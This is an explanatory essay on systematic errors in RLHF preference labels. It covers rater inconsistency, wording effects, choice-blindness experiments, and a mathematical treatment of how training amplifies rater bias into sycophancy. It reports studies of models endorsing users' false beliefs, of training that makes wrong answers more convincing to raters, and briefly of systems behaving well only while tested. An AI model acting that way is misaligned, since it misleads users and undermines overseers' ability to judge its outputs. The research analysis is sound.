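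Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed applying this idea to all of humanity. In his proposal, a very powerful AI system would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured in one another's company. It would then act where these predicted wishes agree. In Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI predicts what people would want if they knew everything it knows and had weighed all the arguments. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compares the process to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. One difference is that Rawls expected people to do the reflecting, whereas here a machine predicts the result.

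Such predictions can go far beyond boxes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted the murder. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the murder as something Fred wants in the relevant sense. He calls this a medium-distance prediction, one that a person would accept only after long education and argument. A person would readily accept a short-distance prediction once somebody explained it, and would find the result of a long-distance one incomprehensible.

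Yudkowsky thinks that people should act on a friend's predicted wishes only if the friend would readily agree once the wishes were explained, because we predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good. He would let an AI system act on predictions that take more explaining, with precautions. The system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's predicted wishes turn out to be too chaotic, it should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

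All such theories face the problem that somebody has to decide what counts as improving a person's judgement. That decision matters little for the diamond, since every sensible procedure includes opening the boxes, but a great deal when Ruth asks whether she must repay the forty pounds that her rich cousin has forgotten. We could imagine a Ruth who knows everything about her cousin's finances, one who has spent a year in debt herself, or one who cares as little about money as the actual Ruth would like to. These versions of Ruth may well give different advice. The order in which she met the arguments might also affect her judgement, as order does when philosophers judge cases.

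If we choose the procedure because it gives the right advice, we must already have some other standard of what is right. If we choose it because it appeals to us now, we are relying on the present judgement it was supposed to improve. Ruth can also reasonably ask why she should obey a hypothetical person who has become so unlike her.

Yudkowsky saw the difficulty and wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". He proposed treating the programmers' procedure as a first draft and letting the people it predicts rewrite it. This would remove some of the programmers' errors. But he conceded that different reasonable first drafts might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. He would accept any of these that gave us a nice place to live, but that condition relies on a present judgement about what would be nice.

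Yudkowsky also considered letting one person look at the predicted outcome and veto it. This would protect us from a faulty prediction, but it would just as readily keep our own errors from being corrected. He thinks that even most American abolitionists of 1800, if shown the year 2000, would have recoiled from its interracial marriages and might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if it would lead there. He left open whether to have a veto.

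Better information may not be enough. Gabriel points out that on David Hume's view a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly about how to get what she wants, and still want to hurt herself or other people. We could say that a rational person would not have such aims, but philosophers disagree about which aims reason rules out. A designer who adopted this standard would mean to stop at a judgement that no one has made, but in practice she would stop at her own choice of procedure.

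### Norms that people with different values could accept

Gabriel instead concludes from this disagreement that designers of AI systems should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it in.

A woman who wants the law to ban her neighbours' religion may be calm, well informed and consistent, and learning more might not change her mind. She has reported her values accurately. But her neighbours have no reason to accept the ban, and she would not accept a ban on her own religion from them, so by this standard her judgement fails as the basis of a rule for everybody. Gabriel says that preferences about how other people behave can restrict those people's freedom if a system counts such preferences like any others. Our criticism of her is weaker than our criticism of the gambler, because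 her judgement can fail this standard even if she is right about what she wants and about religion.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everybody's added together. They think it should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. In the example of the two medical answers, a rater may prefer the confident, inaccurate answer but choose the accurate one if we ask which a good medical adviser would give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current training methods treat judgements about a particular norm as if they were overall preferences. They expect different systems to need different norms, as doctors and comedians do. Their paper covers a lot of ground quickly, and they say they do not aim to settle any of its claims.

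People who agree to look for fair principles still have to agree on how to find them. Rawls asked what principles we would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", if we did not know our own class, race, sex or talents. Suppose ten people must choose between two societies. In the first, nine people have a welfare of 100 and the tenth has 10, for an average of 91. In the second, everybody has 80. As Neuman explains, the economist John Harsanyi showed that someone who has an equal chance of being each person, and who maximises expected welfare, will choose the society with the higher average, which is the first. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever ends up worst off, and so would choose the second. The two disagree about how much risk it is sensible to take, and the veil does not settle that.

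The agreement also depends on who takes part. Animals and people not yet born cannot negotiate, and those who can may ask for too little. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has known only misfortune may be more easily reconciled to it than a person who grew up with better chances. If she accepts a norm that gives her less than her fair share, the norm is unfair even though everyone agreed to it. To judge it unfair, we need to know what her fair share is, or what she would have accepted after a better life, and both questions take us back to the other standards. People can settle by agreement what a system does for now, but it is harder to see how their agreement could determine whether what it does is right.

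### Do people have preferences before we ask?

A person can misreport her preferences only if she had them before anyone asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic doubted that people always have preferences in advance. In the early 1970s they offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and the other gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, with a small loss if either bet failed. The two bets are worth almost the same on average. Many people chose the safer bet, but when asked to price each one, they put a higher price on the riskier bet.

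Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this by how people arrive at their answers. Someone choosing between the bets looks mainly at the chance of winning. Someone naming a price starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and does not reduce it enough for the risk. People often construct a preference when they need one, rather than consulting a ranking they already had, and the question affects what they construct.

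People can regret acting on inconsistent judgements of value. Imagine a woman who prefers the safer of two bets but values it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $4.50. If she holds the riskier bet, she will gladly swap it for the safer one, sell that for $3.50, and then buy back the riskier bet for $4.50. She ends up with the bet she started with and a dollar less. She has good reason to change one of her judgements, even if there was never a fact about which bet she really preferred.

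Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that preferences are constructed, but they say that people construct them from reasons and values. If so, a preference can be mistaken because it rests on a false belief or leaves out something the person cares about. Some preferences also seem to exist before anyone asks about them. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who has never heard of a solar system or a paperclip, but who would still not want anybody to turn a solar system into paperclips. The claim that preferences are constructed is most convincing when a choice is close or unfamiliar. A rater comparing two poems about autumn may be making up her mind for the first time. If she is, her label partly reflects the question she was asked, and a system shouldn't treat it simply as a report of a lasting preference.

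### "By definition" and "good enough"

Some AI researchers think there is a limit to how far anyone can correct people's judgements about value, because humans are by definition the source of information about human values. They accept that human ratings can be wrong because people hurry, lack expertise and misjudge what their own values imply. But they argue that nothing is a human value unless humans hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI system's action, even in the best conditions for judging, then the action does not accord with human values. So people must have some part in checking these systems, perhaps by discussing hard cases or by reviewing principles that an AI has drafted from their answers.

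Their opponents reply that a committee of people is a physical system like any other, so an AI that could predict the committee's verdict could use the prediction without the committee having to meet. But someone would first have to check the predictions, and they can only be checked against what people actually say. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who defend human checking accept that there could be less of it once an AI has proved accurate, but they would keep some because people's values change and a system might behave well only while people are testing it.

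The definition is hard to dispute as a claim about where to look for human values. But it doesn't specify which of people's answers to believe, and "the best conditions" brings back the problem of choosing a procedure. It also leaves open whether a system should act on every value that humans hold. Many people have valued the subjection of others, and a moral realist can agree that this was a human value and still want no machine to serve it.

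Others think the errors matter less than philosophers suppose, because a system that learned our biased values would still keep us safe and give us time to work out what we really value. This fits what Gabriel calls a minimalist aim for alignment, which is to tie AI to some plausible account of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, leaving the search for the best account until later. The disease problem gives this view some support. A system that shared our sensitivity to wording would sometimes choose the gamble and sometimes the certain programme, but either would save 200 people on average.

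Some errors are more serious. Gabriel warns that if a system pursues an objective that is almost right, the outcome that scores best on it could still be disastrous by the standard we care about. Extra time to reflect is useful only if people can still change the system afterwards. If the voters of a slave state in 1800 had trained a system on their judgements, it might have kept those voters safe while they thought things over, but the people they enslaved would have had to wait for them to finish, and then hope that the system could still be changed.

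## Do human preference labels contain systematic errors?

A rater who compares two medical answers can be wrong by more than one of these standards. She might miss a false claim, contradict a score she gave last week, or pick an answer she would reject if she understood it better. Her working conditions affect how likely each mistake is.

### How companies collect labels

To train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors, according to the lecture slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). The contractors ranked four to nine outputs at a time under explicit guidelines. Ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person's habits can shape many labels.

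For WebGPT, a system that answered questions using web pages, OpenAI gave its contractors a 17-page manual and a trial task that staff checked by hand. Most of the contractors had a degree. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison and could consult the sources the model had cited.

Other raters get much less help. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes a common practice in which labellers receive a PDF of instructions and start on real data straight away, without feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) draws together public reports on pay and conditions. Large AI companies often find raters through outside firms, some of which charge far more than they pay the workers, and journalists have described low pay, insecure contracts and high workloads. Most of the evidence about psychological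 strain concerns people who label harmful content, and much less is public about the people who rank answers.

### How does a label compare with a considered judgement?

Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement give us a way to assess this work:

| Rawls's condition | Does a typical label meet it? |
|---|---|
| The person can reach a correct decision | It depends on the question. Most people can tell which answer is clearer, but few can tell which drug dose is right |
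| She has the opportunity to reach one | Yes, with ten minutes and the sources to hand. Probably not, if she has hundreds of comparisons to finish |
| She wants to reach one | Often, but a badly paid rater also has a reason to finish quickly |
| She is not upset or frightened | Usually, though some prompts concern abuse or suicide |
| She does not stand to gain from the answer | Yes. She rarely has any reason to care which output wins |
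| She does not hesitate | Unknown. A basic label records a slight leaning and a firm conviction in the same way |

Personal gain is unlikely to distort preference labels. Ruth had forty pounds at stake when she judged her cousin's loan, but a rater who compares two answers about debt has nothing at stake in either. Labels are worst at recording hesitation, because a rater who must choose between A and B cannot report that she has no view. Survey researchers have found that people's answers change a great deal when a questionnaire lets them say "I don't know".

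If a label fails a condition, we have a reason to check it, but it may be right, since a hurried rater may still choose the better answer.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, think developers should learn from survey designers. They describe RLHF as partly survey research, because it gathers and combines people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a model may say. Survey designers have to show that their questions measure what they are meant to measure, and say which population their sample represents. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short on both requirements, and also in how developers combine and interpret the answers. They rely on OpenAI's public documents, so the company may run checks it has not published.

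They also point out that developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, and then filter out or merge their disagreements. If raters follow an instruction to prefer polite refusals, their labels are evidence of what the developer wants, but may not be evidence of what the raters themselves value. A consistent leaning in a dataset could therefore come from the raters or from their instructions, and the labels alone can't show which.

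The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists related open questions, such as whether hours of repetitive labelling change a person's preferences. Outsiders can do little to answer them for commercial systems. The textbook also reports that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Most of the evidence comes from public datasets and small experiments, and the labels that companies buy may be better or worse.

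### Confident, agreeable and long answers

By 2023 researchers had found several biases in human feedback. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The workers overlooked more factual errors in assertive-sounding answers, and they gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences.

This is a systematic error by the least controversial standard. Tone doesn't affect whether a claim about a drug is false, and a rater who learned that she had missed a false claim would presumably want to change her label.

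In the same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma's team analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. This preference is also systematic, but it isn't always an error. Users are often right, and then an answer that agrees with them is true. If a user says that Wagner is tedious, a rater may think it polite for a chatbot not to argue. The preference is clearly mistaken when the user has a fact wrong and the rater prefers the answer that repeats the mistake.

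The evidence on length is harder to interpret, because a reward model can come to favour long answers even if the raters did not. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that much of the reward that models gained in training came from writing longer answers. Some raters may like long answers too much, but Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of labels and found only a weak correlation (0.16) between an answer's length and its score. When Wu reversed half the labels at random, so that they carried no information about anyone's preferences, the correlation rose to 0.39.

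If raters favour longer answers, we would still need to know why, because a longer answer may cover more of what the user asked. The preference is an error by the rater's own standards only if she would withdraw it after noticing that the extra paragraphs add nothing.

### Scoring the same answer twice

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were barely correlated, as if many people had no opinion and had said something to be cooperative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suspect that raters often do the same. They looked in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100, for cases where one person had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They found 44,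 with an average difference of 35 points, and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | What the researchers think happened | One person's scores for the same response | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference and answered because the task required it | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater made up her mind on the spot, from whatever struck her at the time | A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
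| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the response or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, though not a settled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

These numbers don't measure how common each class is among labels in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. The sorting also depends on their judgement. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of any preference a person might have about the response, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk ended up in that class. A rater who had a clear opinion of a greeting but misclicked would be classified the same way.

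A change in scores doesn't necessarily change a preference label either. Someone in a bad mood might take 30 points off every response she sees and still rank them in the same order.

Raters must choose between two outputs even when they have no preference. If they choose at random, the reward model will score the outputs about the same, which is harmless when they are two versions of "Hello". But if most of them pick the output on the left, or the longer one, the labels will be skewed toward that output although no rater prefers it.

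Ghafouri and colleagues report two very different rates of self-contradiction in PRISM and do not reconcile them, so it is unclear how often people contradict themselves. Their main results give 136 inconsistent pairs of scores among 683, or 20 per cent, where each pair comes from one person judging the same or very similar material. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold gives about 24,100 among 43,900, or 55 per cent. On either figure, the problem isn't confined to a few careless people. The researchers also found that age, education, politics and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company could not solve the problem by hiring a different sort of rater.

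### Changing the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. They picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equally harmful despite the different wording:

| What the prompts ask about | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
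|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Rewording the prompts about the app and the reactor produced large score changes in about the same share of people, but the changes look like random error for the app and systematic error for the reactor. With the app, some people scored the first wording much higher and others the second. These changes nearly cancelled out, so a developer who averaged 100 scores would get about the same result from either wording. With the reactor, the second wording mostly lowered scores, in one case from 100 to 0, and the average fell by 15 points.

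Whether the reactor result is an error depends on whether the two prompts are equivalent. One researcher decided that they were, but the first refers to ignoring alarms and the second to maximising power output, which might sound more like ordinary engineering. By the standard of a person's own other judgements, the raters made a mistake if they would agree, on seeing the prompts together, that the difference doesn't matter, but nobody asked them to make that comparison.

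A supplementary survey tested the effect of wording directly, but only 15 participants scored its two pairs of prompts. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, and the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. The paper also reports that about 13 per cent of participants, or two people, changed any score by 15 points or more. These figures seem inconsistent, because an average shift of nearly 18 points would normally require many more than two people to change their scores that much. The survey therefore justifies little beyond running a proper experiment.

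Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters are also more lenient. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half. If inconsistency were random noise around a shared opinion, we would expect no gap.

But the researchers measured inconsistency differently for this result, by comparing how much a person's scores vary within one type of harm with how much they vary across prompts in general. Suppose Ann scores three prompts about cruelty to animals 90, 95 and 100. Beth scores them 20, 50 and 95, because she thinks the first is mild and the last is vicious. If their scores for other prompts vary equally, Beth counts as less consistent than Ann, and she is also more lenient. Yet she may only be drawing distinctions that Ann ignores, so the 13-point gap could be a disagreement about what is harmful, with no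 error on either side.

The choice of raters still affects the outcome. According to the paper's abstract, leaving out the least consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. An appendix reports 17 reversals when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do, so the 18.6 per cent may combine the two.

Raters can also be consistent but interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. They will disagree about many answers, and a developer might conclude that they have different values when they have only read the instructions differently. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each rater will give the same answer.

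### Changing what raters believe

A rater's choice can also depend on what she thinks the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports an experiment in which researchers primed participants to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities. The priming changed the participants' preferences by a statistically significant amount.

A rater's false belief about an agent can lead them to prefer the worse option. For example, an agent might have a choice between a safe route worth nothing and a risky one that either gains or loses one point. A rater who believes the agent will always handle the risky route well should prefer it. But if the trained agent loses six times out of ten, the risky route is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the safe route is better.

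The rater is mistaken about what the agent can do, but her values may be sound. She is like Fred, who asked for the wrong box because he thought it held the diamond. The error is systematic if many raters share this belief, but it should be among the easiest to correct, since developers can tell raters what the agent can do. The study was about agents that act in a series of steps, so it doesn't show how strongly such beliefs affect comparisons of text.

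Developers can also influence raters in other ways. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preferences people express could be brought closer to the pattern that a learning algorithm assumes. It concludes that human feedback reflects both people's underlying preferences and the interface used to collect it. A developer could use this influence to prevent misunderstandings, but she could also unintentionally produce labels that fit her assumptions better than they fit what people want.

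### Defending a choice one didn't make

Wu tested whether raters would notice if their choice was reversed. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific compared pairs of AI responses, picked the better one in each pair, and then explained why on a separate page. In one trial out of five, this page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

The participants noticed only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never noticed one. One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, and a participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the rival answer, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

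This doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, or quite show that people had no preference. The page displayed only one of the two responses, so participants had to remember the wording of two unfamiliar texts and might reasonably have trusted the page over their memory. Some explanations even fitted the response the person had actually chosen, which suggests that part of the first judgement remained.

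Wu's experiment shows that a rater's explanation can be poor evidence of why she chose as she did, so a developer who asks raters for their reasons may not learn which rule they follow. Some participants gave reasons for the opposite of the choice they had made, and these explanations were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time to write.

Wu also compared the participants' real choices with the existing labels in the dataset, a public collection called HH-RLHF. They agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The dataset's own researchers and raters had agreed 63 per cent of the time. If random slips, equally common in both groups, were the only cause of disagreement, 56 per cent agreement would mean that each person picks the better response about two times in three (0.675² + 0.325² ≈ 0.56). Averaging labels from different people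 would then help a great deal.

Raters may disagree because some of them make mistakes, because they want different things from a chatbot, or because many of the pairs are too close to judge. A developer can't identify the cause from a low agreement rate alone. A high rate doesn't rule out systematic errors either, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.

### Does stress change what raters prefer?

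Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters might develop a common bias because they work in the same place. They propose that people who label under sustained stress come to prefer responses that comfort users immediately, validate their feelings without reservation and delay practical advice.

Suppose stressed raters produce a fifth of all labels, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If calm raters split evenly between the two answers, 53 per cent of all labels will favour the comforting one (50 + 0.2 × 15), and collecting more labels will not change that share.

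Shared conditions could also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the company's estimate less precise but does not change the three-point leaning.

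This is all an untested hypothesis, as its proposers say. They chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how strongly raters' judgements are correlated. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and no one has shown that strain changes preference labels. The most direct test would check whether raters favour reassurance more as they see more distressing material, but this requires records that only the companies hold.

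Even if the effect were real, it would be hard to say whether it was an error. Rawls would set the labels aside because the raters were upset when they gave them. Yet a person who has spent the morning reading about abuse may understand better than a calm colleague what a frightened user wants to hear first. To call her judgement mistaken, we would need to know which answer helps such users more, and a preference label doesn't record that.

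### Do raters accept the rules behind their choices?

Stich and Nisbett argued that people both follow and accept faulty rules of reasoning, but they had better evidence that people follow these rules than that people accept them. This gap in evidence is wider for preference labels, because a label records only what somebody chose, not whether they accept the reasoning behind the choice.

A rater might pick the more confident answer in eight comparisons out of ten for any of three reasons. She might think that confidence itself makes an answer better. She might think that people who sound confident usually know more, which is a sensible rule of thumb with exceptions. Or she might follow no rule and fail to look for mistakes when the prose is smooth. All three would produce the same labels. If asked, she would probably reject the first rule and accept the second. If she then saw a false claim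 she had missed, she would probably change her choice, which would mean she had stopped too soon, as Coppée did with his dice.

Other leanings may survive reflection. A rater who favours responses that agree with the user might, on reflection, say that a chatbot should not contradict people about politics or religion. Her labels and the rule behind them would then be in something like narrow reflective equilibrium, so a critic would have to dispute her values.

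Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people the rules they had accepted alongside the choices that broke them. A developer could do the same with raters, but neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues presented their raters with a rule. So there is good evidence that factors that have little to do with an answer's quality systematically affect labels, but almost none about whether raters would defend this. The 1980 objection depends on people standing by a bad rule, and nobody has yet shown that raters do this.

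This is less reassuring for a developer than for a defender of reflective equilibrium. The gambler can at least recognise his rule and argue about it when someone states it. A reward model is fitted to choices, so it can learn a pattern that no rater considered.

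## What does training do with errors in the labels?

If raters lean slightly towards one kind of answer for a bad reason, the trained model can end up leaning much further than they do. Training can also make a mistake less common, even when the raters were biased towards it. The outcome depends on what else the raters reward and on how hard the developers optimise.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a chatbot can comment on people's business plans agreeably or bluntly, and both kinds of comment are equally good. Unbiased raters would split evenly, but these raters enjoy agreeable comments, and 60 per cent of their labels favour them. This error is systematic, so collecting more labels won't remove it.

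The reward model then turns the share into a difference in scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference that best fits a 60–40 split is ln(0.6/0.4), so an agreeable comment scores about 0.41 points more than an equally good blunt one.

Optimisation comes last. Developers reward the language model for high scores but penalise it for moving far from the model they started with, and the optimisation strength, λ, sets the balance between the two. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(λ × its score) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For two kinds of answer, this gives:

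new odds = old odds × e^(λ × difference in score)

Here the difference is ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds by 1.5^λ. If 20 per cent of the starting model's comments are agreeable, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. At λ = 5 the multiplier is about 7.6, which raises the odds to 1.9 and the share of agreeable comments to about 65 per cent. Other values give:

| Optimisation strength (λ) | Agreeable comments if 60% of labels favour them | Agreeable comments if 52% of labels favour them |
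|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 21% |
| 5 | 65% | 27% |
| 10 | 94% | 36% |
| 50 | over 99% | 93% |

Raters who favour agreeable comments 52 times in 100 look almost unbiased, but with enough optimisation their labels produce nearly the same model as labels from raters who favour them 60 times in 100. In the first column, 40 per cent of the labels favoured bluntness, but only 6 per cent of the comments are blunt at λ = 10.

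Random error can also do damage when labels are scarce, though collecting more labels does solve this problem. A hundred labels from unbiased raters could easily split 55 to 45, and training at λ = 5 would then multiply the odds by about 2.7. With 10,000 labels, similar luck would produce a split of 50.5 to 49.5 percent and multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model any further. In best-of-N, the language model writes several answers and the user receives the one that scores highest. If each comment has an 80 per cent chance of being blunt and the reward model favours agreeable ones, a user choosing from ten comments this way gets a blunt one only if all ten are blunt. She therefore gets an agreeable one 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). The size of the bias makes no difference, because an agreeable comment that scores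 only slightly higher still comes first.

### When training makes an error rarer

The raters' preference for agreement does little harm in this example, because the two kinds of comment are equally good. But suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that she thinks it can. An answer that agrees with her is false. If raters still give agreement an extra 0.41 points but take off one point for the falsehood, the agreeing answer scores 0.59 points less than the correction. Training at λ = 5 will then reduce the share of answers that agree with her from 20 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

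Without the bias, false agreement would have fallen to about 0.2 per cent, so the bias still makes it more than seven times as common. Training on the biased labels reduced false agreement compared with the model before training, but left it higher than training on unbiased labels would have. A claim that RLHF causes sycophancy therefore needs to specify the comparison.

If the mistake is hard to spot, raters might take off only 0.2 points on average. The agreeing answer then scores 0.21 points higher, and training raises false agreement from 20 to about 41 per cent. The same bias is therefore more dangerous when raters know less about the question.

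### When do sycophantic answers earn more reward?

These examples give every answer of one kind the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case, in which every answer has its own. They first derive the exact change in how often a model endorses a user's false belief:

change in share = Cov(agreement, e^(λ × score)) ÷ average of e^(λ × score)

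The covariance (Cov) and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. "Agreement" is 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(λ × score). In the business plan example, those values at λ = 5 are 7.6 for agreeable comments and 1 for blunt ones. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.6 − 1), or 1.06, and the average is 2.32. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.455, so the share of agreeable comments rises from 20 to about 65 per cent, as before.

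The factor 0.2 × 0.8 is the share of answers that agree multiplied by the share that don't. It is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees, and Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge would show effectively no amplification. This inference holds only while λ is moderate. With a bias of 0.41, a model that starts out agreeing 1 per cent of the time will agree about 7 per cent of the time after training at λ = 5 and 37 per cent at λ = 10.

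When optimisation is weak, the theorem reduces to the mean-gap condition, under which sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong optimisation can reverse this result because it favours the very highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth is so clear that it scores 2. Agreeing answers have the higher average (1 against 0.2), and at λ = 1 agreement rises from 20 to 29 per cent. But at λ = 3 it falls to 11 per cent, because the model now mostly writes the very clear corrections. Similarly, a few flattering answers with very high scores could make strong optimisation increase agreement even if corrections scored higher on average.

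Shapira and colleagues then trace the score gap to the raters. For each pair of a sycophantic answer and a correction, they take the share of raters who prefer the sycophantic answer and convert it to log-odds, just as 60 per cent became 0.41. They average these log-odds over all such pairs to measure labeller bias. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, this average equals the average score gap, so a positive figure means weak optimisation will make the trained model more sycophantic.

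If the Bradley-Terry model fits less well, the bias guarantees a gap only if it is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors. For instance, if every relevant share lies between 10 and 90 per cent and the reward model's estimates of these shares are off by two percentage points on average, any bias above about 0.22 guarantees a gap.

Training can reduce sycophancy at first even when raters usually prefer the sycophantic answer. If nine in ten sycophantic answers beat the correction 60 per cent of the time, and the other one is so grovelling that it loses 99 times in 100, raters choose the sycophantic answer in 54 per cent of comparisons. But the average log-odds are −0.09, because the grovelling answer loses so heavily, so very weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic. At λ = 5, the grovelling answers have almost disappeared, the other sycophantic answers have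 become more common, and sycophancy has risen from 20 to 63 per cent. The measure of bias correctly predicts the first small step of training, but not always the outcome.

Raters might favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder to the user, or because they hold the same belief. The second reason should be most common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than having a stranger do the rating.

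### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the mean-gap condition holds by taking questions from public benchmarks and adding a sign of what the user believed. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged an answer the model had already given. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models then scored the answers.

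On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake had a higher average score than answers that corrected it, so training on these scores would have taught a model to repeat the mistake. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged the model. It was similar for three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

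The researchers then used best-of-N selection on a different language model. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. They also compared this model with a version trained with RLHF, which was more sycophantic overall.

This is good evidence that the direction of the score gap predicts the direction of the change, but weaker evidence about why the gaps exist. The instructions to support the user may have made the answers warmer or less hedged, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone, so the reward models may have been responding to style. Some prompts were also odd tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct. Companies often use much larger, private reward models,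 whose gaps could be bigger or smaller.

### Taking the bias back out

Shapira and colleagues also propose correcting for this by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. With the numbers from the business plans, the penalty is 0.41, exactly the amount the raters' bias had added. If training would have reduced sycophancy anyway, the penalty is zero.

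They have not tested the penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman found in 2024 that subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty only restores the starting rate, so a model that endorsed false beliefs 20 per cent of the time at the start will still do so. It also requires a program that detects agreement. Agreement is hard to detect when a model only implies it, and the language model may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

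Somebody also has to know that the user's belief is false. A developer can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but not whether a user is right to leave her husband. A developer who looks up the answer is also no longer treating the labels as the final standard.

### Training can make raters less accurate

So far we have assumed that the raters' errors stay the same as the model changes. But training also changes the answers raters see, and they may judge the new ones less well. Suppose raters catch 80 of every 100 false answers and miss the other 20 because they are unusually convincing. If the convincing ones score a point higher than the other false answers, training at λ = 2 will raise their share of false answers from 20 to about 65 per cent. Raters who are just as careful as before will then catch only about 35 in every 100.

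Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training had made a model's wrong answers more convincing to raters. Their result is now old for this field, but the reason to expect the effect still holds. A developer who measures her raters' accuracy before training may overestimate how well they will judge the trained model.

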